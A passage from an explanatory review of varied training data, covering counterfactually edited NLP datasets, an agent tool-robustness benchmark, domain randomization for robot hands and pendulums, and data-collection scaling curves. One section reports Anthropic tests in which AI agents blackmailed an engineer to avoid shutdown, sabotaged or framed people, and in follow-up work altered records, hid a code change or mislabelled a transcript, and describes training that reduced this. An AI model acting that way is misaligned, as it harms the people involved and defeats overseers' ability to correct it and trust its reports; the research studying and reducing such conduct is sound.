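| Training reviews | Word counts, original reviews | Word counts, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
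| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word counter trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned shortcuts, such as treating "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined set "horror" appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. BERT had much less to gain from the combined set because it already classified edited reviews fairly well.

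Edited reviews are an easy test for a classifier trained on other edits by the same people, so Kaushik and colleagues also tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on a mix of original and edited reviews beat training on the same number of original reviews. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

### Edited pairs against ordinary pairs

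The second task was natural language inference. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The original pairs came from SNLI, a dataset for which paid workers wrote hypotheses about short descriptions of scenes. SNLI contains a strong shortcut. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 69 per cent of the labels right, about twice what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

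Editors made four new pairs from each original, two by changing the hypothesis to fit each of the other labels and two by changing the premise in the same way. The same hypothesis could now appear with all three labels, depending on the premise, which weakened the shortcut. With 8,300 training pairs, the accuracy of the classifier that saw only hypotheses fell from 60.2 to 44.0 per cent when edited pairs replaced most of the ordinary ones.

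BERT, which read both sentences, also improved on pairs with edited premises, from 44.6 per cent right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs to 64.6 after training on the mixed set. But the mixed set lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8 to 73.5. Kaushik and colleagues tested on text from other sources for reviews, but not for inference.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test using MNLI, which poses the same task with premises from ten sources of text. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, separately on the 8,300 mixed pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone, which the editors had started from.

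The mixed set gave no better accuracy on MNLI than the ordinary set of the same size. It gave better accuracy than the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but no more than other extra data. Huang and colleagues argue that if editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, paying for edits has no obvious advantage.

They also ran tests aimed at particular weaknesses. Most showed little difference between the mixed and ordinary sets, but in one the edits clearly hurt performance. That test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the meaning. The model trained on the mixed set, which added thousands of carefully edited examples to the 1,700 originals, did worse on this test than the model trained on the originals alone.

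A small edit also adds little new language. The ordinary set contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences and the mixed set only 42,500.

### What happens to the words nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, think the problem lies in the valid clues that editors leave unchanged. In one example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", then appears once with each label. But "two" also matters, because changing it to "three" would have produced a contradiction as well. Training only on the edited pair therefore doesn't teach a model to use numbers.

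They work this out for a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has three groups of features: genuine clues that editors change, genuine clues that they leave alone, and shortcuts. The groups have means yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμₛ, and all the noise is independent with variance 1. Let a = |μ₁|² be the strength of the clues that editors change. The genuine clues have total strength 1, so |μ₂|² = 1 − a, and the shortcuts also have strength 1.

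An edit moves the first group to the average position of the opposite class and flips the label. The second and third groups stay where they were, so in the edited copies they point to the wrong label. Over the whole training set, this exactly cancels what they predicted in the originals. Least-squares regression then gives the three groups these weights:

- without edits: μ₁/3, μ₂/3 and μₛ/3
- with edits to the first group only: μ₁/(1 + a), 0 and 0
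- with edits to all the honest clues: μ₁/2, μ₂/2 and 0.

A model trained on complete edits learns to ignore the shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. Partial edits also teach the model to ignore the shortcuts, but they make it ignore the second group of genuine clues as well.

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of the third model, on data where the shortcuts no longer predict the label. They report that partial edits give a higher error than no edits when a is below about 0.767. Calculating the errors directly from the weights above gives 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with partial edits, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Under either threshold, editing only a quarter of the honest signal (a = 0.25) does harm, and by the direct calculation it raises the error from 0.17 to 0.30.

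### Training on one kind of edit

To look for this effect in real text, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits into six kinds. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single kind, and compared the resulting model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on each kind of edited pair, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
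|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words helped with replaced words but hurt on all five other kinds of edit, though several of those losses are about as large as the variation between runs. Training on insertions caused the clearest loss, lowering accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases carried over better to other edits, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of them.

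Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fit the theory less well. There, a model trained partly on replaced words was more accurate than an ordinarily trained model on every kind of edit, by almost 10 points on changed numbers. Only 683 of its 9,427 training examples were edited, so the model could still learn other clues from the rest. Training on changed negations again slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases.

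Joshi and He kept a training set at 1,400 inference pairs and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit. With all the kinds included, accuracy was higher than with ordinary pairs. But the edited pairs had an advantage only below about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better above that. This explains why Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300, found no benefit. Joshi and He suspect that further edits mostly repeated the same few kinds, while further ordinary pairs kept adding new clues.

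The theory may also explain why editing worked better for reviews. An editor can reverse an inference pair by changing one word, but has to change most of a review's opinions to reverse it coherently. Review edits are therefore closer to the complete edits in the linear model. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two sets of experiments also used different networks.

### Shortcuts that the edits strengthened

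Adding "no" or "not" is often the quickest way to make a sentence contradict a description. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, "no" is among the ten words editors inserted most often when they rewrote a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Contradictions already made up too large a share of SNLI's sentences with negation words, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased that share.

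They then tested models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise. Training on edited data gave 55.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.3 for the same amount of ordinary data. On the test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6 per cent compared with 57.5, which confirms the earlier result.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and shared words. When more than 90 per cent of the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, entailment is the most likely label in SNLI, and it was even more likely in the edited pairs. This did no measurable extra harm, because models trained on either kind of data were right less than 10 per cent of the time on a test built to expose reliance on shared words.

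The same edits weakened one shortcut, guessing from the hypothesis alone, but strengthened two others. The instruction to change as little as possible was meant to keep out irrelevant differences, but it also encouraged editors to reuse a few convenient words.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped that instruction. They used a language model to write versions of film reviews that kept some resemblance to the originals but changed more of the wording. Training on these versions improved sentiment classification on both similar reviews and text from other sources. In some settings, they worked better than people's handmade edits.

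### Disturbing an agent's tools

Language models now also act as agents, which means that they call software tools to look things up or carry out tasks. Developers can disturb a tool call in many more ways than they can edit a sentence. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, started with 199 requests, each with a list of available tools and a known correct call, and disturbed them in 22 ways. They based these on bug reports from public software projects and on published studies. The disturbances fall into four groups:

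- noisy text, such as typing errors in the request or a reworded tool description
- distractor tools, such as a second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters
- misleading labels, such as a tool whose name suggests that it is cheap while its description lists a higher cost
- temporary errors, in which the first call returns a message such as "timed out" and the model gets a second chance.

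They tested 21 models, most of them small or medium-sized. The table gives percentage accuracy on undisturbed requests and the points lost under each group of disturbances. The first five rows use the same network, Qwen2.5-3B. Each loss is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

| Model | Undisturbed accuracy | Noisy text | Distractor tools | Misleading labels | Temporary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
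| Before tool training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Imitation, clean examples | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, half disturbed | 65.8 | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all disturbed | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
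| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

Typing errors and paraphrases reduced every model's accuracy by less than 5 points, even though wording is an obvious thing to vary when the input is text. Misleading labels reduced accuracy by about 40 points on average, and temporary errors by about 30. Larger models were more accurate on clean requests, but misleading labels and temporary errors mostly reduced their accuracy just as much.

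### Help with errors that training left out

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization to the training data. The existing recipe used reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean examples and rewarded the model for naming the right tool and filling in its parameters correctly. They kept the recipe but replaced the clean examples with disturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 disturbances that can be written into a fixed example. They left out the six temporary errors, which occur only while a tool is running.

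Training on misleading labels reduced the loss from them by 11.9 points. Training on distractor tools had no effect on the loss from distractors. The loss from temporary errors fell by 8.4 points, although the model was never trained on them. A designer who expected training to protect against exactly the disturbances it included would have been wrong about two of these three groups.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that disturbed training made the model more persistent, which may explain the carry-over. After an error, the model trained on clean examples gave up and wrote a message instead of calling a tool again in 380 of 1,194 trials. The model trained on disturbed examples did so in about 240. Some of its additional tool calls were wrong, but it succeeded in about 100 more trials overall.

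Much of the benefit of training on disturbed examples may come from avoiding a side effect of training on clean ones. In the table, the same network lost 23.7 points to temporary errors before any tool training. Reinforcement learning on clean examples raised the loss to 31.5 points, while disturbed examples kept it at 23.1. Still, the model trained on disturbed examples got 41 per cent of the trials with temporary errors right, compared with 37 per cent for the network before tool training and 32 per cent for the one trained on clean examples.

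The scoring also favours retrying. One error is that the user's credentials are invalid or expired, yet calling the correct tool again earns full credit. In real use, the same call would probably fail again, and it might be better to tell the user.

A further experiment tested whether training on other disturbances improves accuracy under misleading labels. Accuracy was 18.8 per cent after clean training, 23.0 per cent after training on noisy text and distractors only, and 30.3 per cent when a training set of the same size also included misleading labels. Training on noisy text and distractors alone thus produced a little over a third of the improvement achieved when misleading labels were included.

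The choice of training method mattered more than the disturbances. When trained on clean examples, the model lost 57.7 points to temporary errors with imitation and 31.5 with reinforcement learning. Practice also helped more than varying any single factor in the robot-arm experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained only a small network on single requests, so it isn't clear how much would carry over to larger models or longer tasks.

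### Good conduct in unlike situations

Developers also use synthetic scenarios to teach models how to behave. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests that put an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to train its models not to choose the unethical option. In most of their experiments, they further trained Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

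Researchers first tried the obvious approach of generating training scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

The team then regenerated the responses with extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in the new transcripts as before, but it now tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent.

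A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. In it, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma they face, so the assistant has no tools and never has to act. The model trained on this data also scored best overall on a broader automated check of conduct, whereas training on scenarios close to the tests had not reduced misconduct on such checks. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training close to a test can hide a problem without solving it.

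An ablation shows that this result depended more on the answers than on how much the scenarios differed from the tests. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the team skipped the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19 per cent, close to the 22 per cent before training. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The team also wrote the answers differently for the advice data and for the scenarios close to the tests, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the situation.

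The presence of tools did matter, though the designers hadn't thought to vary it. Almost all of Claude 4's conduct training consisted of conversations without tools, while the tests gave the model tools to use. The team took existing training conversations, added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the request, and made the background instructions more varied, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Misconduct on the tests then fell slightly but significantly faster during training.

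Fiction also helped, though it resembled the tests even less. Before the usual conversation training, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team doesn't know which features of the stories are necessary.

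All of these results come from a developer testing its own models, and a finite set of tests can't rule out misconduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations very different from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways. In follow-up work, Anthropic tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces, and some altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

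## Setting simulator ranges automatically and from real measurements

Designers must also decide how widely to vary each simulator setting. They have mostly relied on judgement and repeated trials, but some methods set the ranges automatically, either by widening them as long as the policy still performs well or by using data from the real machine. In a 2026 experiment with a simulated pendulum, a few measurements helped far more than a wide range did. OpenAI's experiments with a robot hand suggest that wide ranges can also work well, especially if the policy can remember what has just happened.

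### The robot hand in 2018

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. Each time the block reached the target orientation, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

The team set the ranges by hand and centred many of them on measured values. They varied the block's size by 5 per cent either way, friction by 30 per cent and masses by 50 per cent. They also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delays and small random pushes.

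In an ablation with ten trials per policy on the real hand, the full recipe reached a median of 13 orientations in a row. The median fell to 2 without the varied physics, 2 without the added effects, and 0 with no randomization at all, so the designers were right about both groups. Random noise on the position readings mattered less when a precise motion-capture system tracked the block. Leaving out the noise then cut the median from 13 to 8.5, compared with a drop from 11.5 to 3.5 when cameras located the block less precisely.

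The policy's memory of earlier steps also made a large difference. Policies trained on the same randomized simulations without memory reached medians of only 3 and 3.5, although the team tested them at other times, and repairs had changed the hand in between. In a simulator with no randomization, memory made no difference. Memory probably helps under randomization because it lets the policy work out which block and which hand it is dealing with. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, with 80 per cent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

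Randomization was expensive, though. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience without it and about 100 years with it.

### Widening each range until the policy struggles

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) ran the 2018 policy again for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They had modified the hand in the meantime, and the median fell from 13 to 2. A new policy, trained with the old ranges in an improved simulator, managed a median of 1. The team had spent months tuning those ranges to the earlier set-up. They now automated the job with a method they called automatic domain randomization:

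1. Start with every range at a single value. For the hand's physics, these were values calibrated on the real robot.
2. Pick one factor at random and one end of its range. Set the factor to that end, and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that end, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
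5. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on simulations drawn from all the current ranges, and repeat.

Suppose friction varies from 0.9 to 1.1 times its calibrated value and the step is 0.02. If the policy does well at 1.1, the upper end moves to 1.12. The lower end stays at 0.9 until the policy passes a separate test there, so the range can become lopsided.

Apart from the starting values, the method uses no data from the real robot. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although the designers knew it was about 9.8 in the laboratory. The final ranges therefore show what the policy can handle, but are a poor guide to what the designers were unsure of. They also don't measure how much each factor matters. If a factor had no effect on the task, its range would keep widening, because the policy would pass every test at the edges of the range.

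The team compared policies on the block task, again with ten real trials each. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges from 2018.

| Training ranges | Training time | Mean, simulation | Mean, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
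| Automatic, larger scale | much longer | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two policies with 13.8 days of training differed only in their simulator ranges. The one with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but failed on the robot. The two automatic rows with less training are earlier snapshots of the same run. Training time and range width grew together in that run, so we can't tell from these rows how much the wider ranges contributed.

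To compare widths across many factors, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithms of the ranges:

H = (1/d) Σ log(upper end − lower end),

where d is the number of factors. H was 0.126 for the automatic ranges after 13.8 days. For the policy with hand-set ranges it was at most −0.348, a limit the team found by freezing that policy and widening its ranges until they stopped growing. The difference of 0.474 means that a typical automatic range was at least e^0.474, or 1.6 times, as wide.

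This is strong evidence against reusing old ranges on changed hardware, but weaker evidence that automatic ranges beat freshly tuned ones. The 2018 policy had averaged 18.8 on the hardware its designers had tuned it for, more than the 13.3 of the comparable automatic run. Only automatic runs with much longer training clearly exceeded 18.8.

Gradual widening also made learning faster. New policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges taken from the automatic runs improved more slowly in simulation, and the wider the ranges, the more slowly they improved.

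### The Rubik's cube, and what people still decided

Akkaya and colleagues then used the method to train the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy moved the fingers to carry them out. In the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which takes the same skill as solving it. The full sequence had 43 steps, with 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube.

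In ten trials, the best policy completed at least half the sequence six times and all of it twice. From these trials, OpenAI reported success rates of 60 per cent for a cube that needs 15 face rotations and 20 per cent for one that needs 26, which it describes as a maximally difficult scramble. Both rates relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras measured the angles instead, the rates fell to 20 per cent and zero. A policy trained for about two weeks with the 2018 ranges completed fewer than two steps on average.

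The designers still chose every factor that varied, including friction, gravity, motor delay, sensor noise, lighting and camera position. They also changed the simulator in ways that widening the ranges could not. They noticed that the real fingers bend at the middle joint before the end joint, so they added simulated tendons to reproduce this. The tendons and a new calibration together improved performance significantly. They rounded the edges of the simulated cube's pieces because sharp-edged pieces made its faces too hard to turn. In 2018, the real hand sometimes got stuck because a block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't have. That hand also failed with a ball, perhaps because nobody had varied the parameters for rolling.

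The cube policy coped with some changes that nobody had included in the simulator. It could still turn faces and flip the cube when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they didn't measure how well. They think the policy learns about its surroundings during use. In simulation, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Erasing the policy's memory partway through made the next flips slower again.

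### Using real trials to choose the ranges

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* that the final ranges of automatic domain randomization may not reflect the real world. The most direct remedy is to choose ranges by how well the resulting policy performs on the real machine, as Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) describe in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. AutoFlow later used the same two-level search for optical flow, with error on a benchmark in place of reward on the real machine.

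Vuong and colleagues tested automatic range setting on two simulated walking machines, using a second simulator in place of reality. They searched over the mean and variance of each mass, joint damping and gravity setting. Compared with the starting distribution, the optimized one raised the reward in the second simulator by an average of 102 per cent for one machine and 80 per cent for the other. The smallest improvements in five repetitions were 28 and 19 per cent. The starting distribution used the first simulator's default values and a variance of 1 for every setting, so the experiment shows a gain over an uninformed choice but does not compare the optimized distribution with ranges chosen by an expert.

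This search is slow on a real robot because each candidate set of ranges requires training a policy and then running it. Bayesian optimization can reduce the number of real runs. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried ranges and the uncertainty of each prediction, then uses both to pick the next ranges to try. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) describes BayRn, a 2021 method that uses Bayesian optimization to choose ranges from sparse real data, and DROPO, which fits the ranges to a limited set of data recorded beforehand.

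SimOpt, from 2019, adjusts the distribution of simulator settings until simulated movements resemble real ones. Vuong and colleagues argue that this resemblance is only a proxy for the policy's performance, which is what matters. SimOpt has the advantage of not needing reward measurements from the real world, but it must track objects continuously during the real trials. Du and colleagues designed their method to avoid this tracking by using ordinary video.

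Their method trains a second network alongside the policy. This network receives a video, the robot's actions and a guess at each simulator setting, and estimates whether the true setting was higher or lower than the guess. Simulated videos supply unlimited training examples, since their true settings are known. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw simulator settings close to the current means and train the policy on them.
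2. Draw settings from a much wider range around the same means and train the second network on them.
3. Run the policy on the real robot and record a video.
4. Give the second network the video and the current means, and update each mean ξᵢ by

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + α dᵢ.

Here α sets the step size. The direction dᵢ is positive if the network confidently predicts that the real value is higher than ξᵢ, negative if it confidently predicts that the value is lower, and close to zero if its prediction is uncertain. Suppose the simulated peg weighs 100 grams, the real one weighs 150, and each confident prediction moves the mean by 5 grams. After ten such predictions the mean reaches 150, the network no longer predicts either direction confidently, and the updates stop.

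Predicting which direction to adjust a setting is easier than predicting its exact value, and it can work even when the real value lies outside the range seen in training. On six simulated tasks, the method matched or beat both plain randomization and a version that predicted the values directly. These tests suited the method well because every setting started at half or twice its true value. Du and colleagues also report improvements on a real robot arm. The policy's performance depended most on physical settings such as mass and friction, some of which were hard to infer from video.

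### Choosing among policies that are already trained

A team that tries many ranges ends up with more policies than it has time to test. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, rank policies without running them on the robot. They reason that if randomization has worked, the network should respond to real images much as it does to its training images.

To check this, they record the activity in one layer of the policy's network on its training images and fit a probability distribution to it. They then feed the network a few dozen real images and calculate how probable the resulting activity is under that distribution. A low probability means the real images are unfamiliar to the network. They use the same real images for every policy.

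Familiarity alone proved unreliable for ranking policies. For example, a network that discards most of the image would score high on familiarity but be useless. So Leibovich and colleagues also test each policy in simulated scenes kept out of training. They rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the set of policies, then multiply them. A policy that scores 0.9 in simulation and 0.2 on familiarity gets 0.18, so it ranks below one that scores 0.6 on both and gets 0.36.

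They trained 60 policies to pick up a small cube, with three random seeds for each of 20 randomization set-ups, and spent over 130 hours measuring the policies' actual performance. The combined score ranked the policies more accurately than either part alone. This evidence covers only one task and only randomization of appearance. Still images would be little help in ranking policies trained on different masses or frictions.

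### Measuring a pendulum or widening its range

Time on the real robot is limited, so a team must decide whether to use it for system identification or rely on randomization, which needs no robot time. Rizvi and Tomar measured this trade-off on a pendulum that a weak motor must swing up and hold. A second simulator stood in for the real machine, with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the training simulator started from a guess of 1.0 for both.

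For each real run, they applied random torques and recorded the pendulum's speed with added sensor noise. They then searched a grid of masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3.0 for the pair that best predicted the recorded speeds. They trained a policy for 75,000 steps, either at that estimate or over a range around it, and tested it on the hidden pendulum. They repeated this with five different numbers of real runs and five range widths, using ten random seeds for each combination. The score is the sum of penalties over 200 steps, so values closer to zero are better.

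| Real runs used for measurement | Masses and lengths in training | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | within 50% of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | anything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | the estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | the estimate | −344 |
| 50 | the estimate | −337 |

Ten runs were enough for almost all of the improvement. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, did no better than training on the wrong guess, within the experiment's uncertainty. Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, widening the range around the estimate made the results worse. A range of 50 per cent either way lowered performance by 165 to 198 points, and even 20 per cent lowered it by 18 to 35.

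The estimates didn't have to be accurate for the policies trained on them to get the best scores in the study. Sensor noise biased the fit, and with 50 runs the estimates were still 0.64 away from the true pair on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

Measurement gained only 29 points when the hidden pendulum was closer to the guess (1.5 and 1.2), but 377 when it was further away (2.5 and 2.0). In the second case, widening the range without measuring also helped. Doubling the sensor noise raised the number of runs needed from about ten to nearly fifty.

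Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that they studied only one task with two unknown numbers, and that the "real" pendulum obeyed exactly the same equations as the training simulator, so measurement could hardly fail. Training on the wide ranges may also have needed more than 75,000 steps, and those ranges included extreme pendulums that the motor can barely control. A real robot has friction, slack, delays and contacts that its simulator gets wrong, and adjusting mass and length can't correct those errors. Rizvi and Tomar call this structural mismatch and expect that broad randomization may be more useful there.

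### A guarantee without real data

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, where they prove that randomization can succeed without real data. They define the gap as the reward of the best policy for the real world minus the reward of the policy that randomization produces. In an episode of H steps, the gap can be at most H.

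The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches reality exactly. It also assumes that it's possible to get from any situation to any other within D steps on average, so a single mistake can't ruin an episode. The block task breaks this condition because a hand that drops its block can't pick it up again. Finally, training must find the policy with the best average reward over all the simulators, and that policy must be able to use its memory of the episode.

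Suppose there are M simulators, and some policy loses at most C in each of them compared with the best policy for that simulator. Its losses then total at most MC. The policy from domain randomization has the best average across the simulators, so its losses also total at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

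It remains to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that explores at first and then acts on what it has learned, and this leads to

gap ≤ constant × D √(M³ H log(MH)).

Apart from the logarithm, the gap grows with the square root of the episode's length, H, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If the simulators all differ clearly from one another, the gap grows more slowly, roughly as a power of log H. They also prove that in the worst case no policy can keep the gap below about √(DMH).

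When ranges are continuous, the probability of drawing the exact real setting is zero. The guarantee then requires that similar simulators give similar rewards, and its main term is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If a designer draws mass and length independently from 0.3 to 3.0, the chance that both fall within 0.1 of their true values is (0.2/2.7)², about 0.5 per cent. Widening a range that already includes the true value lowers this probability and so weakens the guarantee.

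### Why the theory and the pendulum agree

Whether the policy has memory explains much of the apparent conflict. In a simple example, a machine has two buttons, only one of which works, and a policy earns a point each time it presses the working one. The left button works in half the simulators and the right button in the other half. A policy without memory can't use the results of its earlier presses, so over 100 presses it averages 50 points across the two kinds of simulator. A policy with memory tries one button, switches if nothing happens, and scores at least 99. If the team tests the real machine first and trains only for that machine, the policy scores 100.

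Measurement supplies the missing information before training, and memory supplies it during use. Rizvi and Tomar don't mention giving their policy memory, and the standard version of the learning algorithm they used has none. A policy whose only inputs are the pendulum's current angle and speed can't distinguish a heavy pendulum from a light one, so it has to compromise. Rizvi and Tomar explain the wide range's failure in much the same way, saying that a single policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each. Nobody has repeated their experiment with a policy that has memory, so it isn't clear how much of the 400-point gap memory would close.

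The theory also guarantees little for such a short task. With only ten simulators and D = 1, the expression in the bound for 200 steps is √(1,000 × 200 × log 2,000), or about 1,230, while the largest possible gap is 200. Ignoring the constant, the bound is uninformative until an episode lasts roughly 12,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also compare their policy with the best possible one, not with a policy trained after measurement, so their results don't imply that measuring is a waste of time.

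Experiments with policies that estimate the physics during use support this explanation. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a policy an extra network that infers properties such as mass and friction from recent movements. These policies did better than ones trained on the same randomized simulations without the estimate, both on a standard control task and on a real arm pushing a box. The best way to train the extra network differed between tasks.

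The theorem and the pendulum study both assume that some setting of the simulator reproduces reality, so neither covers structural mismatch. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Valassakis and colleagues in which, under such a mismatch, adding random forces during training competed well with more elaborate adaptation. OpenAI's robot hand is stronger evidence for wide ranges. Its simulator treated soft contacts as rigid, so no setting would have made it exact, yet the policies trained with the widest ranges did best on the real hand. But the team had calibrated the hand before widening the ranges. And on the Laikago, where a soft-motored policy already worked, randomization only made the robot slower.

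## Measuring which examples and factors help a trained model

Even with sensible ranges, a team has to decide how much data to collect for each factor and which examples to keep. To divide a budget between factors, researchers can vary the amount of data for one factor at a time and measure how the success rate changes. To choose between examples, they can estimate how much each one helps or harms the model. Data chosen by these measurements has often produced better models than data people thought was good, though the gains are less dependable than the best results suggest.

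### A curve for each factor

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* describes a method for robot arms that learn by imitation. The team starts with about 30 demonstrations per factor, each of which varies only that factor, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside all the demonstrations for one factor and train a policy on the rest.
2. Put them back in stages, train a new policy at each stage, and measure its success in target scenes with settings absent from the training data. Four policies are often enough.
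3. Fit the curve

success = 1 − a(n + m)^b, with a > 0 and b < 0,

where n is the number of demonstrations for this factor and m is the number of all the others.

4. Do the same for the other factors, extend each curve by the number of demonstrations the budget allows, and collect data where the predicted gain is largest.

Suppose a model trained on 120 demonstrations, of which 30 vary the lighting and 30 vary the camera, succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Success falls to 40 per cent without the lighting demonstrations and to 48 per cent without the camera demonstrations. If n is the number of demonstrations that vary a given factor, the fitted curves are about 1 − 54/(n + 90) for lighting and 1 − 4.93/√(n + 90) for the camera. Sixty more demonstrations would then raise success to 70 per cent if they varied the lighting, but only to 63 per cent if they varied the camera.

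Drawing a curve for every factor takes a lot of resources, so the team usually drew one for each pair of factors and split the budget evenly between the two factors in the best pair. The table shows average success (%) on five simulated tasks after adding demonstrations in four ways.

| How the budget was spent | 20 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| On the pair with the steepest curve | 54.9 | 66.9 |
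| On the factor with the lowest success | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Equally on every factor | 48.1 | 55.4 |
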